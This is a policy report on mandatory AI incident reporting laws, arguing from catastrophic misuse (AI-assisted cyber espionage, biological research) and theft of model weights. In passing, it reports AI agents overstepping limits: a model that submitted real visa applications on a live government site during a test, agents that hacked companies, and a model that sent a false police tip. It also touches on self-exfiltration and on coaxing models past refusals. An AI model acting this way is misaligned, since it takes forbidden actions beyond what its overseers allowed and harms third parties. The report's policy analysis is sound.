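# Catastrophic Misuse and Model Theft as Reasons for Mandatory AI Incident Reporting

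## Incident reports, model weights and the laws in brief

Mandatory AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell a government when certain serious events occur. California's requirement has been in force since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act includes a related one. Two of the main reasons for these requirements are catastrophic misuse and model theft. Catastrophic misuse means deliberately using a model to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. If a model is stolen, its developer can no longer control who uses it or for what.

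### What an incident report is

An incident report is a notice that a developer sends to a public authority after something has gone wrong. It can be very short. According to the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's form covers the date, why the event is reportable, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time. The notice goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York it will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Members of the public can also file reports. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymised summaries.

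Developers already produce many other safety documents, which are easy to confuse with one another. Suppose a company is about to release a model that might be good enough at biology to help someone make a pathogen.

In a safety evaluation, a developer's staff or outside testers probe a model under controlled conditions before release and score how much help it gives. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests are limited because testers look for the failures they anticipate, while real use brings attacks and purposes that nobody planned for. An incident report concerns an event that took place, whether before or after release. An event inside the company can be reportable, and several of the best-known cases of 2026 happened while developers were testing their models.

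The company will also have published a safety framework, which commits it to a standing policy on how it judges whether a model is too dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it guards its unreleased models and how it would respond to an incident. In addition, California requires a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the company's assessments of the risk from using its models internally. The summary goes to the same office as the incident reports, but is due whether or not an incident has occurred.

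Public incident databases are compiled from outside the companies involved. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone about alleged harms and near harms, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that draws on reputable news media. If a company discovered a theft and kept quiet, a database would have no news story to collect. Company reports are also limited, because a developer can report only what it notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

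A whistleblower's disclosure comes from an employee, possibly against the company's wishes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, the term all three states use for reportable events. These employees are the most likely to know when a developer has failed to make a required report. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. An incident need not have occurred. The developer may not punish them for the disclosure or use a contract to prevent it.

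### Frontier models and their weights

The laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that developers train with very large amounts of computing power. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract or answering questions about chemistry. During training, a computer processes a very large amount of data and gradually adjusts a very long list of numbers to improve the model's outputs. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model turns an input into an output, so for most purposes they are the model.

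Producing the weights takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, but copying them takes far less time and equipment. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would occupy one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Most users never have direct access to a model's weights. They send a request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. Because every exchange passes through these computers, the developer has several chances to intervene. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers: automatic filters screen requests and answers, slower and more thorough checks examine anything the filters flag, and further monitors periodically review the accumulated logs. If a customer seems to be working on a weapon, the developer can refuse the request, close the account or call the police.

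Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see or log requests. They can also train the copy further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, which will keep working even if the developer changes every password and withdraws the model from sale.

Someone who steals a large model's weights still needs suitable hardware to run it, and the stolen copy does not include the developer's later improvements. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They have chosen to give up control over how these open-weight models are used, and a thief would gain little by stealing them.

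### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Three kinds of danger run through the debate, and plain examples separate them better than definitions do.

Misuse occurs when a person intends harm and a model does what he asks. For example, a man with an ordinary paid account might tell a model that he is a safety inspector and coax it into giving him working instructions for a nerve agent.

In a model theft, an intruder might get an engineer's password and copy the weights from the developer's servers to a computer abroad. The model itself has done nothing, and the theft hurts nobody that day and may never hurt anyone.

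*Loss of control* means that a model acts outside the limits its developer or user set, without anyone directing it to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a real example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. None went through, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

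Three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that makes a similar distinction. As Hoefer explains it, a "control incident" originates with an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. If an outsider plants hidden instructions that make a model misbehave, the result is not primarily a control incident under the guidance, because someone was directing the model.

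The categories still overlap. A thief may want the weights in order to misuse the model without its safeguards, in which case the theft matters largely because it enables misuse. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would be a case of both loss of control and exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of the systems meant to hold it. California's legislators considered the whole range in their statute's opening findings, which refer to catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions" and list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

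This report is about misuse and theft, but it also discusses loss of control, because most of the recent disputed cases involve it and the arguments about them help show how these laws would treat a stolen model. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), Anthropic has reported that some of its models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

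### The laws, and whom they cover

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "serious incidents" to be reported. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the law he later signed. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and their June 2025 report recommended incident reporting among its near-term priorities. SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

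New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would follow, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act's main definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois became the third state when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first state to require independent safety audits. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026, California's governor told state agencies to draw up further safety rules, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*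 (2026).

The United States has no general federal statute of this kind. Merken and Scarcella explain that the existing duties apply to companies of every sort. A company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. These rules fit a theft of weights poorly, because weights are not customer records and a privately held developer has no public shareholders to inform.

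Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, which would set uniform national rules on incident reporting, audits and risk assessment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In October, a White House task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but the announcement does not have the force of a statute.

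Whether a company falls under the three state laws depends first on computing power. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second (roughly the peak speed of a chip built for AI), would need about 116 days of continuous use at that speed to reach the threshold. The count includes any later training the developer adds, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the threshold to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

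A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and submit the regular summaries of internal risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* fines only large frontier developers for unreported incidents, as does the Illinois General Assembly's law. A smaller frontier developer must therefore report incidents in those states but does not face this fine for failing to do so.

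The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act does not combine it with a revenue test.

Thresholds like these deliberately exclude some developers. California's legislators wrote that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might eventually pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further laws. For now, developers of models behind the frontier may report incidents voluntarily. The state laws also define a frontier developer as one that trains models, so a business that only runs another company's model has no duty to report. If weights are stolen, the duty falls on the company that lost them, not on the thief.

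## The argument from catastrophic misuse

The case for reporting misuse is mostly about warning time. A developer may see that one of its users is preparing something terrible while the people who could stop him know nothing about it. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. A frontier model can materially help someone cause mass harm.
2. The developer is often the first to see signs that someone is trying.
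3. A government can do things with a warning that the developer cannot. It can investigate the suspect, warn likely targets, alert health or security agencies, and notice when several companies have each seen part of the same plan.
4. The warning must therefore reach the government while there is still something to prevent or contain.

These premises support having a reliable channel for warnings. Whether the law must require companies to use it depends on how often they would otherwise stay silent.

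### What counts as a catastrophic risk

"Mass harm" is vague, and California's legislators replaced it with numbers. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

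- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute then makes several exclusions. One is for information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model of any size). If a model repeats a passage from a published microbiology textbook, the resulting risk does not count. A developer can't use this exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

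The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military cyber operation that used a frontier model would not count however much damage it did. It does not cover harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a chemical plant uses a model to write its shift reports and a fault in its separate control software causes an explosion, the explosion would not count because the model did not contribute to it.

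Under a separate provision, a loss in equity value is not property damage. If hackers cost a company $200 million in repairs and its market value falls by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts towards the threshold.

The definition changed during drafting. In July 2025 the threshold was more than 100 people, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text halved that number, which widened the definition, but other edits narrowed it. The July text covered harm from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the enacted text covers only a single incident. A gang that used a model to steal $1 million from each of 2,000 firms, or $2 billion in total, might still fall outside the law if each theft counts as a separate incident.

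The July text also covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By the time of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September *SB 53* analysis (2025), which lists a series of changes made to meet opponents' concerns, the bill had dropped "assist" and counted a cyberattack only if the model carried it out without meaningful human supervision. Excluding supervised attacks is odd for a law that is partly about misuse, since a misuser is normally a person supervising a model. The law still covers expert help to someone making a nerve agent, but not to someone attacking a power grid.

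### How much models help attackers

The evidence on hacking is more direct. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

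The model often overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Later cases suggest that the espionage group's method spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that criminals and lone individuals had adopted it. In one case, suspected affiliates of a criminal collective broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

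Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and it does not measure how many Anthropic missed or how much damage any of them did.

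The cyberattack clause in California's definition would probably not have covered the espionage campaign even if it had caused $2 billion in damage, because people authorised the move to active exploitation and made the final decisions about which data to take. The July wording would have covered it.

The evidence on biological weapons comes largely from tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) collected developers' own findings up to June 2025. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI wrote that several evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

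The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the science, found the same caution at several companies. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, they released models in 2025 with heightened safeguards after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The tests did not show that the models would provide such help. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the review found substantial uncertainty about how much these capabilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing such weapons. Someone who can answer a virologist's exam questions still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

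Anthropic's September 2026 report adds five cases of real users whose work could have supported biological weapons development. In one, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The requests came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, but the filters confined the work to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In a third, the newer Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

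Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence that Claude's help poses an imminent biological threat. The same research could lead to a vaccine. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The first premise is therefore well supported for serious computer crime and plausible but unproven for weapons that kill many people. Anthropic does not report any deaths or billion-dollar losses from these cases.

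Most of this evidence also comes from companies describing their own products. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair about the biological cases, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. The International AI Safety Report does support the claim that criminals are actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. But the complaint also supports reporting to a government, since a confidential report can include the names that a public one leaves out, and an agency can compare them with what it already knows.

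### Who sees the signs, and who can act

The clearest support for the second premise is a case involving conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude why. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually had to piece together such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. In this case, a private company could read about the failure the same day.

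Developers don't see everything, however. The virologists' platform sent some of its traffic through a service with "zero data retention", which keeps no record of the exchanges. It also sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. In the 2025 espionage case, the attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms and were eventually detected only because their activity was sustained. By then they had broken into some of their targets. And if someone runs an open-weight model, or a stolen copy of a closed one, on their own machines, the developer sees nothing.

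A developer that does notice suspicious activity has few ways to respond, and closing an account does not stop the person behind it from returning. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of the virologists' platform, improved its own filters, and told other companies and the authorities, but the operator regained access within days.

A government can get a warrant, question a suspect or inspect a laboratory. It may also be able to connect reports that mean little separately. Suppose one developer sees a user asking how to grow an organism, and another sees the same user asking about the ventilation of a particular building. Neither company has much reason for alarm, but an agency that received both reports would have a great deal.

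This third premise is weaker for suspects abroad, who account for most of the cases that Anthropic describes in detail. American police cannot enter a state laboratory in a hostile country. A warning about such a laboratory is still useful to intelligence agencies and diplomats, and to health officials deciding which vaccines to stockpile, but it is unlikely to stop the laboratory's work.

### A day, a fortnight, or after the deaths

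A hypothetical case shows how much depends on timing. At nine on a Monday morning, a developer's automatic filter flags a conversation about a dangerous pathogen. By half past ten, an analyst has read three weeks of the account's history. The user began by asking about general microbiology and has steadily narrowed his questions to one organism. The model refused some questions and answered others.

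At two in the afternoon, a biologist at the company concludes that some of the answers went beyond what a textbook offers, and that the user writes like someone with access to a laboratory. At four, the company closes the account and preserves its records. The company now has a possibly false name, a payment card, some network addresses and a good idea of the user's skill. It does not know whether he has a sample of the organism, works on vaccines, or has also been asking another company's model.

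If the company reports within 24 hours, then by Tuesday morning the police can ask the bank who holds the card and ask the laboratory, if there is one, whether he works there. Health officials can check with suppliers for recent orders and tell hospital laboratories what to look for. Other AI developers can search for the same user. If he turns out to be a vaccine researcher, a phone call or two may settle the matter. An early report could also come before the company closes the account, which matters because closing it alerts the user. The drawback is that the company has had only a day to consider the case, so its report has little detail and may be wrong.

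A report sent after 15 days can describe what happened much better, perhaps with a list of related accounts and a considered view of how much the model helped. If the user is months away from having anything usable, there is still plenty of time to stop him. But he has known for two weeks that the company cut off his access, and he may have opened a new account, switched to an open-weight model or moved his materials. If he already had the organism on that first Monday, the report may come too late to prevent anything.

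If a developer reports only after people have died, its records can still help doctors identify the organism and help police find the culprit before he tries again, but they can't help the first victims. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates naturally would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. The developer might read about the deaths in the news and have no reason to connect them with an account it closed the month before. A duty that begins only when a model has contributed to deaths might then never take effect, because the one company with the relevant records doesn't know that they are relevant.

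Neither of California's reporting deadlines, 24 hours and 15 days, would apply on that Monday. For misuse, the law requires a report only of harm that has resulted from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has yet been hurt.

Early reporting has a real drawback, which is that it would include legitimate scientists like the vaccine researcher. If Anthropic had reported every research effort from its 30-day search, a government would have received about 35 reports from one company in a month, most of them about ordinary science. An agency that gets too many of these reports will start skimming them. Some scientists might also avoid the safest models, or stop asking them useful questions, if they thought a query about a virus could get them reported to the police.

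### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding when to regulate AI risks face what the first International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called an "evidence dilemma". If they act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make protection impossible. The risk of waiting counts against the common objection that catastrophic misuse is speculative and that governments should wait for proof before they regulate it.

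In his veto message for SB 1047, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Newsom agreed that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, but he rejected the bill because he did not think it was informed by an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. After the veto, he convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took no position on any particular bill.

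Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers need not rely only on harms that have already happened. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They also concede that the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attack was still unclear, though growing, and that experts' estimates of when society-wide harm might occur ranged from a few months to decades. They therefore favor policies that produce evidence, such as adverse event reporting. The term comes from medicine, where doctors and manufacturers report unexpected harm from drugs and vaccines.

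Proponents of mandatory incident reporting expect four benefits from it. Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had thought to list in advance. Companies that saw a problem coming might fix it before it became expensive. Government and industry would have a standard way to pass information to whoever needed it. The system would also be fairly cheap, because companies would have to file reports only when an incident occurred.

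Mandatory incident reporting meets much of the objection that catastrophic misuse is unlikely, because the burden on companies depends on how much they have to report. If the sceptics are right, companies will have little to report and the burden will be small. The reports will also show whether the sceptics are wrong. A ban on releasing certain models would be equally burdensome whether or not the danger is real.

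Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Someone has to define reportable events clearly and read the reports. The estimated cost to the US cybersecurity agency of handling mandatory cyber-incident reports is billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues think the benefits far exceed it. Some evidence on vaccine reactions also suggests that people often ignore reporting rules even when they are mandatory. A lack of reports could therefore mean that nothing has happened, that companies have failed to notice an incident, or that they have decided not to report it.

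Their advice on the first difficulty fits poorly with their argument. They recommend starting with a "tightly defined set of harms", so that reports are consistent and the important ones don't get lost, and widening the criteria later. This suits medicine, where side effects are common and a pattern emerges from many small cases, but catastrophes are rare. If companies report only catastrophic harm, the system will produce no evidence about catastrophic misuse until the first catastrophe, and the dilemma will remain unresolved. To learn anything sooner, a government would need reports of attempted misuse.

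The working group mainly wants data that regulators can learn from over months and years, while the argument from misuse supports a system for warning authorities quickly. California's legislators wanted both. Their findings refer to monitoring the effects of AI after release and to telling public authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks". One form sent to one office may not serve both purposes well, because investigators would rather have a bad report immediately than wait for the complete and careful one that statisticians need.

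### If the information is available elsewhere

Another objection is that models tell people only what they could have found anyway. Bommasani and colleagues take this objection seriously and recommend that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond existing technologies such as search engines. SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information reflects the same idea.

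A capable person who can't get help from one source may well find it in another, including other AI tools. Some of these are specialised biological tools, which are separate from general-purpose chatbots. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the 2026 review, reports that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards.

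This argument is weaker against reporting than against restricting what models say, where it has some force. Help from an expert who looks at a particular failed experiment and suggests what went wrong differs from facts in a library, and the virology results concern the expert's kind of help. More importantly, a warning can be valuable even if the model told the user nothing new. Someone who asks how to spread a disease through a building has revealed an intention, and the police would like to know about it whether or not the answer is in a textbook.

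SB 53 doesn't reflect this second point. Its definition depends on how much the model contributed to the harm, so it excludes a user who clearly intends harm but gets a useless answer. Any reporting duty on frontier developers can cover, at most, what they are in a position to notice, which leaves out someone who uses only open tools on his own computer.

### If the police already have channels

Developers already share information with governments and with one another. Anthropic notified the authorities about the espionage campaign and the virologists' platform, although California's law did not require it to. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum has piloted the exchange among Amazon, Anthropic,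 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the industry's case for sharing near misses and other early warning signs through voluntary channels. It argues that this sharing depends on trust, and that companies will disclose less if taking part exposes them to penalties or triggers a legal duty to report. Mandatory reports, in its view, should cover precisely defined incidents. It also warns that very short deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports.

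This point has some merit, and the account in the made-up case is the sort of early signal the forum has in mind. But the existing channels have gaps. The pilot covers six companies, and in May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to extend sharing to government partners. An agreement among companies can help each of them block the same user, but none of them can arrest him. The cases in which Anthropic contacted the authorities show that a willing company can find the right official. They are little evidence of what happens when a company is unsure whom to call, or when its lawyers advise it to say nothing.

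A reporting duty could simply require a developer to use one of these existing channels. The Frontier Model Forum's best point is that requiring companies to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the federal government or another state agency, but does not require it to. A tip about a man with a pathogen could therefore reach the state on time without reaching an agency able to act on it.

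## The argument from model theft

A developer that catches someone misusing its model can close the account, and it has a record of what the person asked. A thief with a copy of the weights has no account to close and leaves no such record. The argument for reporting model theft starts from that loss of control:

1. Nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy.
2. The thief can train the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, and can run it where the developer can't watch or ban anyone.
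3. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and it won't see any harm that follows.
4. The thief may be a state.
5. A government that hears of the theft can still limit the damage.

If these premises hold, a developer should tell the government once it finds that someone has stolen its weights, regardless of what the thief has done with them. Anthropic (2026) proposes such a duty in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments published in June. Developers would have 15 days to report any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone had been harmed. California's law requires developers to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

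### What the thief gets

Most later work on model theft builds on a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study concentrates on model weights because they are the product of everything that makes a frontier model expensive to develop. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and an imitator would also need the data and the know-how.

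According to RAND, someone who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), or under $7 for a million words.

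A well-funded gang could afford the hardware to run a stolen model. A model that takes up a terabyte would just fit in the memory of a single server with eight 141-gigabyte chips. Running thousands of AI agents at once would take a data centre, so a state could get much more out of the same theft than a gang could.

A thief could also remove the model's refusals without much difficulty, using the same training methods that people routinely use to make and publish versions of open-weight models that do not refuse. A developer can reduce this risk somewhat by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because training a model not to refuse does not give it knowledge it never had. But this works better for the details of a nerve agent than for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

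The first two premises therefore hold for any thief with money and some technical skill. The first premise has a small exception in the hours after the theft, when the only stolen copy may be on one drive carried by one person.

### Events that resemble a theft

Several other events also cost a developer some control over its model, and the argument applies to them to different degrees.

Unauthorized use of a model belongs with the argument from misuse if the user never obtains the model's weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models,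 without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was still running on computers it controlled, which would not be true of a stolen copy.

A thief may also want a developer's training methods. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations with a hidden recorder. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a conference-room television. The criminal complaint does not state a purpose for the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data.

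Once leaked, training secrets are as hard to take back as weights. RAND points out that some, such as a model's architecture, are small enough for an engineer to memorize. But whoever learns them still has to build the model, which takes chips, data and months of work. A duty to report every leaked idea would also be unworkable in an industry where engineers often move between rival companies. The theft argument gives little support to such a duty, although companies have good reasons to tell the police about spying, such as when they find a hidden microphone.

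*Distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, is a harder case. Developers legitimately use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can also do it without permission by sending a model millions of questions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed a later campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, over nine times the earlier total.

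In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies and conclude that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some of the details should be read with caution. The warning lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period.

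A company that distills a model ends up with its own weights, which the original developer can't recall or monitor, and Anthropic argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The theft argument applies to that extent. However, the copy imperfectly imitates only some of the model's abilities, and every question used to make it passes through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore detect the campaign, ban accounts and, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training.

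Distillation also has no obvious moment when a theft takes place. If the law treated it as an incident, a company might have to decide which of several thousand suspicious accounts to report, and when. Anthropic leaves distillation out of its proposed list of reportable incidents and recommends separate channels for developers to tell the government and one another about it. This seems better, because regular exchanges of information suit a continuing campaign more than a single notice does.

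Deliberate open release is the most awkward comparison for the theft argument. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone what a thief would have taken, including the ability to remove the model's refusals, and can't take them back. Anyone who thinks losing control of weights is dangerous should therefore worry about publication too. But publication is public, so the government can learn of it without a report, and the developer has had a chance to test the model first. The theft argument is about warning people of something they don't know, and whether developers should be free to publish powerful models is a separate question.

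### Whether a developer could stop a state

RAND's study identifies 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study estimates how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations. It also sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A company at SL1 can keep out amateurs. SL3 is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is meant to withstand a state that has made the company a top target.

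Companies do not publish their security levels. *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with the companies' stated aims.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and eleven of these covered the security of model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, which evaluates AI models, found that the earliest policies committed developers to protecting more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. These commitments do not necessarily cover the most capable thieves. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied in May 2025, was designed to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not states that specifically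 target the company. Anthropic reasoned that models at that level would add little to what such states could already do.

Anthropic was more worried a year later. In its June 2026 proposals, it describes weights as high-value targets for "sophisticated state actors" and warns that a model isn't safe if someone can steal it. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force, a group working on defences against such attackers, has been developing prototypes and trying to turn the top security level into a standard that companies could adopt.

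Attackers are also improving, partly because of the models that developers are trying to protect. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), an analysis on a personal blog, notes that offensive hacking was the largest cause of changes in Anthropic's report, including changes to the appendix on weight security, although it is not one of the four dangers the company formally rates. A smaller group with good AI agents may now be able to carry out an attack that only a state could have carried out in 2024.

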